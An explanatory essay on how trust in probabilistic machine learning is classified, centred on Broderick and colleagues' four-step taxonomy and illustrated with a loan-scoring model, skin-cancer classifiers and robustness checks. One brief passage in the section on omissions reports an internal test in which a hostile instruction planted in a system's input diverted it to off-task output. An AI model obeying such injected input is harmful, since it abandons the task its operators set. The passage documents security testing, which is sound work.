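# How trust in machine learning is classified, and where experts' trust can fail between a question and a decision

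## What does it mean for an expert to trust a machine-learning analysis?

Machine-learning methods automatically find patterns in data and use them to predict new cases or to choose between actions when the outcome is uncertain. Banks use these methods to decide who gets a loan, hospitals to read medical images, and news magazines to forecast elections. Most of the people these decisions affect can't check the analysis themselves and rely on an expert's word, so it matters what the expert's trust consists of and what it is based on.

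In *Toward a taxonomy of trust for probabilistic machine learning*, Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2023) address this problem for one broad class of methods. They focus on trust in the quality of the decisions people make with an analysis, and they divide the analysis into four steps at which that trust can fail.

### From loan records to a score

Suppose a lender wants to know which applicants will repay. It has records of 1,000 past loans, each showing the borrower's income and other debts, and whether the borrower repaid. These records are the training data.

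An analyst then picks a model, a mathematical form for the relation between what the lender knows about an applicant and the chance of repayment. One common choice adds up a weighted total,

total = a + b × income − c × debt,

and turns it into a probability between 0 and 1 with the formula p = 1 / (1 + e^(−total)). The model leaves the numbers a, b and c open. An algorithm is the procedure that finds them. It might start from a guess, measure how badly the resulting probabilities fit the 1,000 known outcomes, shift the three numbers a little in the direction that reduces the misfit, and repeat until further shifts hardly help. The code is the software that carries out this procedure on an actual computer, along with the humbler scripts that read in the loan records and put every income into the same currency. When a new applicant arrives, the lender enters her income and debts and gets back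 a number such as 0.88.

Any of these parts can be faulty while the rest are fine. The records may all date from boom years, or the formula may leave out something important, such as the borrower's job security. The algorithm may stop too early. A script may read monthly incomes as yearly ones and still give the lender a normal-looking number between 0 and 1.

### What makes a method probabilistic

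Broderick and colleagues call a method probabilistic when it uses probability theory to handle uncertainty. The lender's model produces a probability for each applicant. A Bayesian analysis also assigns probabilities to the unknown quantities inside the model.

Suppose the lender opens a branch in a new town and wants to know what share of borrowers there will repay. Experience elsewhere suggests about 90%, and the analyst chooses to give this starting belief, called the prior, the weight of 20 imaginary loans, 18 of them repaid. The branch then makes 20 real loans, and 15 of them, or 75%, are repaid. The simplest Bayesian model adds the two sets of counts, which gives 33 repayments out of 40, or 82.5%, between the prior and the new records. If the branch had made 200 loans and seen 150 repayments, the same prior would have raised the estimate only from 75% to about 76%, because the real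 loans would have far outnumbered the imaginary ones.

The 82.5% summarizes the posterior distribution, which is how the model spreads probability across all possible repayment rates, given the data. Most of that probability lies between roughly 70% and 92%, a wide range for someone deciding whether to keep the branch open. In more complicated models, analysts can't find the posterior by adding up counts, so they approximate it by computer and have to trust the approximation too.

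The lender can check the model's stated probabilities against what past applicants did. Of all those to whom the model gave a 90% chance of repaying, about 90 in every 100 should have repaid. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen is called calibration. Broderick, Gelman and colleagues (2022), in the preprint of the same paper, note that the check assumes that future data will come from the same source as the data behind the check, and that this is often somewhat wrong. A model can also be well calibrated without being useful. If 85% of all borrowers repay, a model that gives every applicant an 85% chance is perfectly calibrated on average but doesn't help the lender choose between them.

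### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

A loan officer approves an applicant because the model's score is 0.95 and the bank's rules oblige her to follow it. This behaviour is reliance. She may not trust the model, since trust is an attitude. She trusts it if she accepts that it will help her lend to people who will repay, even though it might not. Trustworthiness is the model's capacity to do what she trusts it to do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust* also distinguishes trust from trustworthiness, but Duenser and Douglas (2023), in *Who to Trust, How and Why*, find that writers on AI ethics repeatedly confuse the two. People can distrust a trustworthy system or trust an untrustworthy one, so the aim is warranted trust, which is trust that results from the system's actual trustworthiness.

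Reliance is easier to measure than trust, and researchers sometimes use it as a proxy. In *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development*, Baltes, Speith and colleagues (2025) criticise studies that equate programmers' trust in an AI tool with how often they accept the code it generates. Acceptance also depends on time pressure, the task and how serious a mistake would be. They point out that many developers adopt these tools despite distrusting their accuracy. The loan officer may likewise rely on an analysis she distrusts, and no one could tell this from a log of her approvals.

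Trust is also specific to a task. Duenser and Douglas give the example of a medical decision-support system: a user may expect it to give sound medical advice, but not legal advice. A lender might likewise trust its model for small consumer loans but refuse to use it for mortgages.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers would say that a machine can be reliable and that people can rely on it, but that it is a mistake to talk of trusting it.

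The argument goes back to Baier's 1986 essay *Trust and Antitrust*, which shaped much of the later debate. Baier argued that trusting people, unlike merely relying on them, means relying on their good will. Immanuel Kant's neighbours used his regular habits as a clock. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have let them down, because they had relied on his habits and not on his feelings towards them. Had they trusted him, he could have betrayed them. Baier also observed that people may keep relying on someone they no longer trust. After a poisoning, for example, shoppers may have no choice but to keep buying food from the same shop.

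*Limits of trust in medical AI* (Hatherley, 2020) applies this account, and several related ones, to medicine. Hatherley contrasts a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave at nine every Monday with a patient who trusts the doctor who has treated him for 15 years. Both count on another person, but only the patient trusts that person. Hatherley argues that patients can at most rely on an AI system, as the burglar relies on the homeowner, because the system has no motives and so no good will. He also argues that trusting a clinician places an obligation on her, and people can blame her if she fails to meet it. If an AI system misdiagnoses a patient who then dies, blaming the system makes no sense, so people look to the designers, the supervising clinician or the hospital. He therefore prefers the term "reliable AI". He thinks the distinction matters beyond terminology, because doctors may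 come to owe deference to systems that outperform them, and patients would then depend on something they cannot trust in the full sense.

Good will is weak support for this conclusion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that people trust strangers without presuming any good will, and that a confidence trickster relies on his victim's good will without trusting the victim. According to Nguyen's *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, most theorists have since dropped Baier's emphasis on good will. The usual replacements are responsiveness to the fact that someone is counting on you, or a commitment to do what they are counting on you to do. A credit-scoring model is capable of neither, so these replacements don't make room for trust in machines either.

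Several defenders of machine trust have offered a different starting point. Ferrario, Loi and Viganò (2020), in *Trust does not need to be human*, reply to Hatherley that one can discuss trust in medical AI without assuming that trust describes only relations between humans. Nguyen describes a kind of trust that people have in objects. A climber who trusts her rope has stopped thinking about whether it is reliable, and she feels something sharper than disappointment when it fails. He presents this as one form of trust alongside the interpersonal form, not as a replacement for it. Mainz argues in *Medical AI* that even if Hatherley is right about the concept, people mostly care whether medical AI is reliable. An international panel of experts, in *Finding Consensus on Trust in AI in Health Care*, settled on a minimal definition in which trusting an AI system means giving it discretionary power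 over a specific health-care task.

These functional accounts also have critics. *(E)-Trust and Its Function* (2023) uses the appeal to function against them. It argues that trust helps people cope with their vulnerability because the trusted party can respond to it, and that people should direct their trust at those they can hold responsible, since narrow AI systems cannot respond. *Beyond Abstract Compliance* (2026), which draws on African philosophical traditions, treats trust as a relationship that people build over time, and holds that technical criteria are necessary but not sufficient for it. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) raises a more practical concern by separating trust in a machine's performance from moral trust. Its example is a weapons system that would pass a check of performance alone, because it reliably finds enemy vehicles and guides weapons into them, but that never takes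 account of civilians nearby.

A functional notion of trust is enough for judging an analysis, provided that people describe the task fully. The lender's analyst needs to know whether the old loans resemble the new ones and whether the script read the incomes correctly, and the answers are the same whether she calls her final attitude trust or confidence. Hatherley's point about blame still holds, but it concerns who must answer for a bad score and doesn't help her tell a bad score from a good one. *Making Trust Safe for AI* (2023) also points out that accounts that restrict trust to agents limit people's ability to distrust machines, and an expert sometimes ought to report distrust.

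### Two groups of experts

Broderick and colleagues ask how far "informed experts" can trust the decisions that result from an analysis. These experts are the original analysts and their peers in universities, industry, journalism and other public service, or working independently. The paper leaves aside the trust of lay people, which also depends on matters such as the political climate. Broderick and colleagues think this narrow focus still serves everyone else, because other people typically rely on these experts to vouch for the result.

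A loan officer or a doctor fits neither description well. Both are experts in their field and act on the model's output, but they did not build the model and usually cannot inspect it. Experts of this kind are professional users, while analysts are the people who build or review the analysis. One person can be both, as in the two case studies of Broderick and colleagues, where the data analyst was also the subject expert. In a bank or a hospital, the roles more often fall to different people.

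The two groups make different mistakes because they have different evidence. The analyst can open the loan records, change the formula and rerun the code. Her typical mistake is to accept an assumption she could have tested, such as that next year's applicants will resemble last year's. The loan officer sees a score on a screen. She may follow it when it is wrong or override it when it is right, and she has little to judge it by beyond its track record and the word of whoever approved it. But she can talk to the applicant, who may mention that he lost his job yesterday. An analyst's mistake also does wider damage than an officer's misjudgement of one loan, because it affects every officer who uses the score and, through them, the customers. *Patient Perspectives on Trust in Artificial Intelligence–Powered Tools in Prostate Cancer Diagnostics* describes people in a position like the customers'.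 The patients' trust in the AI rested on their earlier good experience with health-care professionals and on trust in those professionals' expertise.

A professional can reasonably trust a model without being able to look inside it. *Physicians’ required competencies in AI-assisted clinical settings*, a systematic review, reports the argument that doctors regularly and successfully gave aspirin for pain before anyone understood how it worked. They relied on its results. The argument applies to a scoring model only if someone has recorded the model's results for patients or borrowers like those the user is now assessing.

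### How much trust is enough

Trust comes in degrees. *Trust in AI-assisted health systems and AI’s trust in humans* cites the sociologist Diego Gambetta, who describes trust as a subjective probability that another party will act in a beneficial or at least harmless way. Nguyen's account also allows for degrees, since a disposition to stop asking questions can be stronger or weaker. An analyst might trust a model enough to let it sort applications but still want a person to read every refusal.

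Trust does not require perfect accuracy either, because every model simplifies the world and gets some of it wrong. Broderick and colleagues say they do not promise a perfect analysis, much as careful testing never removes every bug from software. An expert needs to know whether the likely errors are large enough to lead to a bad decision. Suppose the lender earns €100 on a loan that is repaid and loses €600 on one that is not. Lending then pays off, on average, when the chance of repayment is above 600/700, or about 86%. If the model's scores are five percentage points too high, an applicant with a score of 95% has a true chance of 90% and is still a good risk. But an applicant with a score of 88% has a true chance of 83%, and the lender loses about €19 on average on each such loan.

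## How has trust in machine learning been classified?

Researchers have built classifications of trust in machine learning around each of four questions. If a lender loses money because its scores are five percentage points too high, for example, it can ask whether the model was ever good enough for the job, whether the loan officers had sound reasons to trust it, what evidence they relied on, or where in the analysis the error entered.

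### The qualities of the trusted party

One widely used classification comes from the study of organisations. In 1995 the management scholars Mayer, Davis and Schoorman proposed that people judge someone's trustworthiness by three qualities. Ability is competence in a particular domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the person who trusts. Integrity means keeping to principles that the trusting person accepts. *The relationship between trust in AI and trustworthy machine learning technologies* (Toreini, Aitken and colleagues, 2019) applies the scheme to machine learning, together with a later addition, predictability.

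A bank customer can judge a loan adviser on ability, predictability, benevolence and integrity. She may think he is good at his job but suspect that he cares more about his commission than about her. Only ability and predictability apply easily to a scoring model. Toreini and colleagues argue that when nobody can see inside a model, people can judge benevolence and integrity only indirectly, through the organisation that builds or uses it. They find such trust hard to justify after recent large data breaches and scandals.

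Lee and See adapted the idea to machines in a 2004 paper on automation, using the headings performance, process and purpose. Performance is how well the system does its task. Process is how it works and whether that suits the situation. Purpose is what its designers built it for. The lender's model might perform well on last year's applicants and use a sensible process that weighs income against debt, but still be the wrong tool for mortgages because its purpose was small consumer loans.

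These headings help a person say what she doubts, but they are less useful to an analyst looking for a fault, because "ability" covers nearly everything that can go wrong in an analysis. A lender's model lacks ability if it was trained only on boom years, or if it is given monthly incomes entered as yearly ones, but the lender would fix those two problems in different ways.

### Whether the trust is warranted

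In *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2020) argue that trust in an AI system always concerns a contract, meaning a specific behaviour the user expects from it, such as predicting correctly or not discriminating by race. A model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can keep it. A person trusts the model on that contract if she believes it can keep it and accepts being vulnerable to its actions, which requires her to see some risk.

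Trust is warranted if it is caused by the model's trustworthiness. To test this, one imagines making the model better or worse at keeping the contract while leaving everything else the same. If the person's trust would change as a result, it is warranted. Suppose a loan officer trusts a scoring tool because its screens look professional. Good screens and good models often go together, since a well-funded developer may produce both. But if someone put a worse model behind the same screens, her trust would not change, so it is unwarranted even if the original model is excellent.

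The idea of a contract also clarifies what it means to trust a model to be correct. Take a model that answers yes or no and is right half the time, no better than chance. Suppose an explanation of its behaviour shows that it is usually right about salaried applicants and usually wrong about the self-employed. Its accuracy is still 50%, but the officer can now rely on it for salaried applicants. Jacovi and colleagues conclude that trust in a model's correctness depends on being able to tell the cases it gets right from the cases it gets wrong, which a high average score doesn't make possible.

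"Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence" divides the causes of warranted trust into intrinsic and extrinsic ones. Intrinsic trust comes from the model's reasoning. The user has to understand how the model actually reaches its answers, and that process has to match her own idea of good reasoning in the field. Even a credit model simple enough to print on one page therefore gives no intrinsic trust to someone who doesn't know what a good credit decision looks like. Extrinsic trust comes from the model's behaviour, as when patients trust a doctor with a long history of correct diagnoses. It requires a trustworthy model and a trustworthy evaluation, in which the test cases resemble the cases the user will meet later.

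An expert's opinion is one source of extrinsic trust, and the main one for most people affected by an analysis. Jacovi and colleagues point out that the expert need not trust the model herself, because its decisions may pose no risk to her. By their definition, an analyst who approves the lender's model but has nothing to lose from it has assessed its trustworthiness without trusting it. She looks for the same faults as she would if she were at risk, though she may look less carefully.

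The framework is weakest where one person relies on another's judgment of a model. Jacovi and colleagues treat whether an expert deserves belief as a matter of trust between humans, and they say their definition of warranted trust doesn't apply there. But the same causal test seems usable. If the bank's analyst would have approved a worse model just as readily, the loan officer's trust in the approved model doesn't depend on its quality, even if she has good reasons to respect the analyst.

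### The evidence behind the trust

The distinction between intrinsic and extrinsic trust reflects a wider dispute about whether people need to understand a system or only to know that it works. In *Understanding AI Trustworthiness*, Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 43 papers from two AI ethics conferences and found the same disagreement. Some papers base trustworthiness on transparency, and others on demonstrated reliability, however opaque the system is.

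The philosophers Juan Durán and Nico Formanek defend the appeal to reliability with computational reliabilism, a position they developed for computer simulations. On this view, a person is justified in believing a computer's result, even without following each step, if it came from a reliable process, meaning one that gives correct results most of the time. Past successes, software tests and expert judgement can count as evidence of reliability. Doctors reasoned in much the same way when they prescribed aspirin before anyone understood how it worked.

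A process is reliable only over some range of cases. Even if a model has been right about 95% of salaried borrowers, the lender has little reason to believe it about the self-employed. Inspection can help, because an analyst who sees that the model relies heavily on job tenure has reason to expect errors on people who have no employer. But inspection depends on the analyst's ideas about good reasoning, which may be mistaken, and it doesn't show how often the model errs. A track record is better evidence for cases like those already seen, and inspection is most useful when an expert has to judge whether that record will carry over to new ones.

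In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners in March and April 2026 about AI that generates code and text in software engineering. The practitioners largely agreed that a trustworthy system does what it should, does so consistently and does nothing else. They disagreed about how to establish that a system meets this standard, and the researchers sorted their answers into four kinds of trust.

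Operational trust rests on measured outcomes. A development lead in airline crew planning said that airlines had long used schedules from optimisation software without being able to see how it worked, and that what mattered was to keep measuring the results. This approach works when results arrive quickly. In his business, AI was most valuable in recovering from disruptions, where feedback takes seconds, and least valuable in monthly planning, where it takes weeks. Operational trust is harder still for a lender, because a borrower may take years to default.

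Engineering trust comes from disciplined staged testing and risk analysis. A consultant on underwater vehicles described breaking a customer's wish for one-button operation into some 250 parts, each of which his team had to take seriously. Engineers once gave a $5 million vehicle more autonomy without repeating the tests, and in a controlled trial it went off course after the third obstacle and triggered its emergency stop. This approach falls short where the demands are highest. A software architect for driver-assistance systems with a target of one failure per 100 million hours said that the tools to demonstrate such a figure for AI don't yet exist.

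People who rely on statistical trust accept that outputs vary and consider a system correct if it stays within an agreed margin. An architect of defence surveillance systems took this view, but said his customers struggle to say what margin they would accept. The approach suits probabilistic models well, since a single default doesn't refute a predicted 90% chance of repayment. People who rely on containment-based trust assume the model is untrustworthy and put safeguards around it. For example, a team that runs a government's digital services never gives its language model access to citizens' raw personal data. Containment can be expensive because it can require duplicate models and extra infrastructure.

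Bosch and colleagues stress that these kinds are not successive levels, and that one organisation often combines several. They chose their interviewees for variety, so the study can't show how common each kind is. It does contribute to the dispute over whether to rely on inspection or track record, because containment requires neither. A lender that caps the size of any loan its model can approve limits the damage without learning anything new about the model.

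### The stages of an analysis

The remaining classifications follow the stages of building and using a model. Toreini and colleagues describe a chain of trust that runs through data collection, data preparation, feature extraction (choosing and computing the quantities the model will use), training, testing and inference (using the model on new cases). Trust gained or lost at one stage can affect the others, sometimes much later. For instance, cleaner data may reduce a model's bias, but users will trust the model more only once they see better results or read about them. The chain can loop, since developers collect new data and retrain the model. It includes privacy, one of the main concerns when an organisation collects data, and sudden losses of trust, such as when a data leak is discovered.

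In *The State of the Art in Enhancing Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Chatzimparmpas, Martins and colleagues (2022) reviewed 200 papers on using graphics to examine models and surveyed 27 machine-learning practitioners. They divided trust into five levels: the raw data, the labelled and processed data, the learning method, the trained model, and the evaluation of that model against users' expectations. They assign an issue that concerns several levels to the lowest one, because early faults spread to everything built on them. One respondent had worked with Parkinson's patients who wore wrist sensors. When a patient cut the grass, the model mistook the movement for a tremor. The respondent's team had found it hard to see how the data came about, and they could not have discovered the cause of the movement by improving the mathematics at a later level.

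The five levels cover the user's own biases, which many technical schemes omit. However, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues use "trust" and "trustworthiness" interchangeably, so their levels don't separate a fault in the data from a user's doubts about the data. An analyst needs to distinguish the two because either can occur without the other and they call for different remedies.

Broderick and colleagues give the most explicit account of what an expert takes on trust during an analysis. They describe the analysis as a descent from a real-world goal to code a computer can run, followed by a return. In the lender's case, the goal is to lend to people who will repay next year. The analyst can't work on that goal directly, so she replaces it with something more concrete, and repeats this until she has code. Each replacement is one of the four steps.

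| Step | What the lender's analyst now works on | What she takes on trust | What links this level to the one above |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data step | Explaining who repaid among 1,000 past loans | Results from these records will hold at other places and times | Replicability: fresh data would give similar results |
| Formulation step | Finding the weights that best fit the 1,000 outcomes | The model and the measure of fit capture what the lender wants | Suitable proxies, and results that are stable under other reasonable models |
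| Algorithm step | Shifting the weights until the misfit stops falling | The procedure solves the mathematical problem | Theoretical guarantees, such as a bound on the error |
| Code step | Running a script | The software does what the procedure prescribes | Fidelity of the code to the algorithm |

The return starts when the script finishes and outputs three numbers, which the analyst reads as the solution to the mathematical problem. She then interprets that solution as a finding about the 1,000 borrowers, for instance that debt mattered more than income. Finally, the lender applies the finding to other people. At each level on the way up, the output should match the goal the analyst set there on the way down.

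Trust at one level doesn't guarantee trust at another. Broderick and colleagues call the code the bedrock of the analysis because nothing above it can be relied on if the code is wrong. But flawless code may solve the wrong problem. Reproducibility, which they discuss at the level of the code, doesn't guarantee correct results. A script that misreads incomes will give the same wrong results every time anyone runs it on the same records.

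Partway up, the questions also begin to depend on people's goals. Whether an algorithm finds the best-fitting weights has a definite answer, but whether those weights serve the lender's purpose depends on what the lender wants, and reasonable people may disagree about it. Broderick and colleagues reject poor communication between statisticians and the people who know the field as the explanation for this difficulty, because it remained in both of their case studies even though one person filled both roles.

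### One failure, classified four ways

Broderick and colleagues mention a model for detecting skin cancer that had inadvertently learned from surgical ink. Doctors draw on the skin around spots they consider suspicious, so ink and cancer tend to appear in the same photographs. A model that responds to the ink can look accurate on these photographs but do badly on patients no doctor has marked.

Under the classification by qualities, the model lacks the ability to diagnose unmarked patients. Lee and See's headings are more informative because they separate the model's good performance on the available photographs from its bad process. Neither scheme shows the developer that the ink is the problem.

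A dermatologist might trust the model because of its test results. The contract she cares about is that the model will detect cancer in new patients, marked or not. The model can't fulfill that contract, so its trustworthiness can't have caused her trust. Jacovi and colleagues would attribute her mistake to the evaluation, whose photographs didn't resemble her future patients. This explains what was wrong with her reasons for trusting the model, but not whether the developer should change the photographs or the model.

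The model's good record concealed its reliance on the ink, which a map of the pixels that influenced the diagnosis could expose. A record of results on unmarked patients would have exposed it too, so the example does not show that inspection is better than track record. Of the four kinds of trust in the interviews, operational trust would probably catch the fault only after some wrong diagnoses, while staged tests could catch it earlier if someone thought to include unmarked skin. A team that relied on containment might crop the ink out before the model received the picture.

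A classification by stages shows the developer which part of the work to fix. In the scheme of Chatzimparmpas and colleagues, the problem belongs with the raw data, the lowest level it affects. Broderick and colleagues discuss it both as a fault of formulation, because the developer turned diagnosis into predicting a label from everything in the picture, including the ink, and under the data step, as a reason to doubt that the results will hold for new patients. But the stages don't show whether the dermatologist could have noticed the problem, or what she did with the diagnosis.

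Dividing trust by stages is most useful to an expert who has to find and repair a fault, while the division between warranted and unwarranted trust is more useful to someone deciding whether to act on a model's output. The two classifications fit together well, because the contract is a statement of the goal at the first stage, and the requirement that test cases resemble future cases is the assumption behind the data stage.

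### What the four steps leave out

Broderick and colleagues leave out the trust of lay people, as well as privacy and security. They regard privacy and security as important to trust in how others use data, but their own subject is the quality of decisions. Their December 2021 preprint mentioned privacy and security only in a footnote, and they added the discussion of whose trust they meant in the later version.

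There is good reason to leave out privacy, because a lender's model could leak every applicant's income and still predict repayment perfectly. Security is harder to separate from the quality of decisions, because an attacker can ruin the decision itself. The defence architect interviewed by Bosch and colleagues described an internal test in which his team put a hostile instruction into the system's input, and the system began producing output about puppies instead of ships. The data step does not fully cover such attacks, even though the input was unlike anything the developers had planned for. That step prompts an analyst to think about how the world may change, not about how an attacker might search for the input that does the most harm.

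The reason given for leaving out lay people is that they rely on experts to vouch for an analysis. They do rely on experts, but not always because they trust them. Toreini and colleagues cite the sociologist Brian Wynne's work on people who act as if they trust expert institutions because they depend on them and see no alternative. An applicant who needs a loan may be in this position. The four steps can improve the analysis she depends on without giving her any way to tell that it has improved.

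Some choices also belong to two steps. A script that reads monthly incomes as yearly ones belongs to the data step, which includes processing the data, but also to the code step, because it is a bug. In their case study of microcredit (small loans in developing countries), Broderick and colleagues put the choice of what counts as a benefit in the data step and the decision to study the average benefit in the formulation step, although both settle what the analysis is about. The overlap matters little when one analyst works through all four steps. But in a bank where one team prepares the data and another builds the model, each may assume that the other has checked the script.

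The taxonomy has a larger gap between the model's output and the user's decision. All four numbered steps lead down to the output, so the taxonomy doesn't cover a loan officer who overrides a correct score or follows a wrong one, although either mistake can spoil the decision just as a bug can. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues do include the user's biases, and they note that researchers rarely address them.

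The steps also assume that somebody chose the data and the mathematical problem with the decision in mind. This isn't true when a loan officer uses a general-purpose language model to assess an application. The developer trained the model on text collected for other purposes, and the officer may not know what was in it. She can't examine the data step, so she has to rely on extrinsic evidence, such as the model's answers on old loans that the bank has never published. The test needs material that wasn't in the model's training data, and one practitioner told Bosch and colleagues how difficult it is to build such a test. The four steps still apply to it, because the officer's instructions to the model formulate the problem, and the old loans are a data set that may not resemble next year's loans.

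### Where research concentrates

Broderick and colleagues use their taxonomy to sort existing research on trust, and report that much of it concerns the algorithm step. Papers on approximating a posterior distribution, for example, routinely include mathematical proofs about the method. They suggest that researchers favour this step because it is possible to settle fairly objectively whether a method solves a precisely stated problem. They see analysts checking far less often whether the mathematical problem in an individual analysis serves the real one. Such checks take extra work and require judgements that others can call subjective.

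This is the impression of experienced researchers, who give no count, and other reviews support it only in part. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues found that most of their 200 papers dealt with interpretability and explanation, which they place at the level of the learning method. Their finding matches the researchers' impression about the level but not about the kind of work, because explaining how a method behaves is a different task from proving that it solves a mathematical problem. In the 43 papers that Mehrotra and colleagues reviewed, transparency was the most frequent of the standard dimensions of trustworthiness, appearing in 21, while reliability appeared in three. Thirty-four of the 43 described no explicit procedure for verifying or validating trustworthiness. Outside statistics, then, the neglected work may include basic checks that a system does what its developers claim.

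If the explanation about objective answers is right, methods will have the most published support where questions are easiest to settle, so judging an analysis by that support can mislead. A lender's analyst could cite a proof that her algorithm finds the best-fitting weights but have nothing comparable to cite for the belief that next year's applicants will resemble last year's, even if that belief is more likely to cause a bad loan.

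### Does using a taxonomy improve decisions?

Broderick and colleagues compare their scheme to software testing, where engineers find faults more easily when they can examine one part at a time. They hope dividing an analysis into parts will likewise lead to more targeted work on trust. Their evidence is two case studies of their own analyses, of microcredit and the 2020 US presidential election. These show that the four steps can organise a real analysis, but not that the steps would have changed it, because the team found and corrected errors in the election forecast during 2020, before the taxonomy appeared.

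The other classifications have similar support. Chatzimparmpas and colleagues asked practitioners which graphics they thought would help them trust a model, but didn't measure whether the graphics improved decisions. Bosch and colleagues propose that AI systems are trustworthy only when the authority people give them fits the organisation's safeguards, but leave this hypothesis for others to test.

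Researchers could test the taxonomy directly by planting known faults at different steps of an analysis, asking one group of analysts to review it with the taxonomy and another without, and comparing the faults each group finds and the decisions each recommends. Until someone reports such a comparison, the argument for the four steps is that each is tied to an assumption an expert can check.

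## How can the data fail to represent the decision they are meant to inform?

In the data step, the lender's analyst assumes that her 1,000 past loans resemble the loans the lender is about to make. That assumption can fail because the records cover the wrong people, because they leave out or distort something important, or because the world has changed since someone collected them.

### People, measurements and time

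The 1,000 loans all went to people the lender had approved. Suppose its officers used to refuse applicants with heavy debts unless they had unusually secure jobs. The heavily indebted borrowers in the records would then have repaid well, and a model trained on those records would predict that heavy debt doesn't raise the risk of default. If the lender used the model to approve indebted applicants in general, many would lack secure jobs and default. Another 10,000 loans picked by the same officers would make the estimates more precise but wouldn't correct their bias. Pollsters face a similar problem when one party's supporters answer surveys less often.

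Even in a randomized trial, the participants may differ from the people the decision affects, because random assignment only makes the treated and untreated groups comparable with each other. Freund and Hopkins (2023), in *Towards Practical Robustness Auditing for Linear Regression*, give the example of a drug trial in Boston whose results support using the drug nationwide.

Measurement involves choices that aren't visible in the final spreadsheet. The lender might record a loan as repaid if the borrower was never more than 90 days late in the first year, so a borrower who stops paying in month 14 counts as having repaid. Broderick and colleagues mention that research on small loans in rural Mexico requires deciding whether a household's goats count as consumption or investment. Time and money also limit what data researchers can collect. If the lender never asked about job security, its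 analyst can't recover that information by choosing a better model.

Even a perfect sample with perfect measurements describes the past, and conditions can change. Loans from boom years give little evidence of how borrowers will repay in a recession. A lender can also cause the change. Once applicants learn that low debts raise their scores, some will move debts into a relative's name, and recorded debt will stop predicting repayment as it used to. The same problem arises when a model moves to a new place, as when a hospital adopts a sepsis model trained on another hospital's records.

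### Surgical ink and random seeds

The skin-cancer example from the previous section shows how much an accident of data collection can affect a classifier's results. Winkler and colleagues (*JAMA Dermatology*, 2019) tested a classifier already on the European market on images of 130 skin lesions, 23 of them melanomas and 107 harmless moles. They showed it each lesion without surgical ink, with ink, and with the ink cropped out. Without ink, the classifier detected 22 melanomas and wrongly flagged 17 moles. With ink, it detected all 23 melanomas but wrongly flagged 58 moles. With the ink cropped out, it wrongly flagged 3 moles.

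In this test the classifier missed only one cancer on unmarked skin, and the harm from ink came through false alarms. The model could therefore have been acceptable in a clinic that photographed lesions before marking them, but a clinic that marked them first might have sent many healthy patients for surgery. Neither clinic could have learned this from an average accuracy figure. In 2021 Winkler's group reported that the scale bars in many skin images could also cause false alarms, so the problem was not limited to ink.

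Ordinary tests can also fail to show how a model will behave in use, even if it passes them all. Suppose nearly all of the lender's salaried borrowers live in the city and nearly all of its self-employed borrowers live in the country. One model could predict repayment from employment and another from address, and both would score about equally well on past loans. Their predictions would differ for a salaried applicant in a village, and the records contain too few such people to show which model is right.

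In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020), D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification. They trained sets of models on the same data with the same procedure, changing only details such as the random seed, a number that fixes the random choices made during training. Models in the same set scored almost identically on ordinary test data but diverged on tests designed to resemble difficulties in real use. For example, models that detect eye disease differed more on photographs from a type of camera missing from the training data.

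Miller, Taori and colleagues later compared large numbers of models in *Accuracy on the Line* (2021). They found that for many changes in the data, though not all, models with higher ordinary test scores also did better after the change. A higher test score is therefore usually some evidence that a model will do better in a new setting, but it doesn't help an analyst choose between models whose scores are nearly equal, the situation D'Amour and colleagues described.

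### What the usual checks assume

The most direct way to check whether a result replicates is to repeat the study with new data. In 2015 a group of psychologists, the Open Science Collaboration, published repeats of 100 studies. Of the originals, 97% had reported a statistically significant effect, meaning one that chance alone would rarely produce, but only 36% of the repeats found one. Even when a result replicates, applying it to a decision requires assuming that the cases being decided resemble the ones studied. If the lender collects another 1,000 loans from the same boom and gets the same result, it has learned that the result wasn't a fluke of the original borrowers, but nothing about recessions. Replication can also be expensive and slow, and the lender has to decide about today's applicants before it knows whether next year's loans will be repaid.

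Analysts therefore often use the data they have to imitate fresh data. In cross-validation, an analyst splits the records into, for example, ten parts, trains the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats this until each part has been the test set once. In the bootstrap, the analyst draws new data sets at random from the old one, with some records appearing several times and others not at all, and measures how much the result varies between draws. Like a calibration check, both methods assume that future cases will come from the same source as the existing ones. This assumption is easy to overlook when the split is random, because loans from the same month and branch end up in both the training and test data.

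A stricter test splits the loans by time or place. The analyst can train on loans made through 2022 and test on those from 2023, or leave out one branch at a time and predict its loans from all the others. This is closer to how the lender will use the model. But Broderick and colleagues note that even these tests assume future data will follow a past trend or symmetry. For example, leaving out one branch at a time shows how the model might do at a new branch only if that branch differs from the old ones about as much as they differ from each other.

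In a stress test, an analyst examines how a model performs under a chosen condition that matters in practice, such as a recession, a new camera or ink on the skin. The test therefore does not assume that the future will resemble an average of the past. It can expose a fault that thousands of ordinary test cases miss, but only if someone has thought of the condition and can find or make suitable data. The cropped and inked images provided such data for skin lesions with little effort. A lender with no records from a recession would have to invent them, and the value of the test would then depend on how realistic they were.

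Documentation helps people decide which of these tests to run. A datasheet for a data set describes where the data came from and what anyone did to them afterwards. A model card describes a model, the data used to train and evaluate it, and the measures used to judge it. If the lender had recorded in a datasheet that all the loans came from approved applicants in boom years, a loan officer at another bank could see the problem without opening the records. But these documents don't test anything. They depend on the writer knowing which facts would matter later, and a developer who hadn't noticed the ink wouldn't have recorded it. They also depend on somebody reading them with a particular decision in mind.

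### Dropping a few observations

All these checks need extra data, or at least an idea of what might change. *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* (Broderick, Giordano and Meager, 2021) presents a check that needs neither. It searches for a very small part of the data, often less than 1%, whose removal would reverse the conclusion. If such a part exists, a study of a slightly different population might have reached the opposite conclusion.

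Trying every small subset is impractical. A data set of 400 observations has more than a billion subsets of four, so running a one-second analysis for each would take over 33 years. The researchers use calculus to avoid this search.

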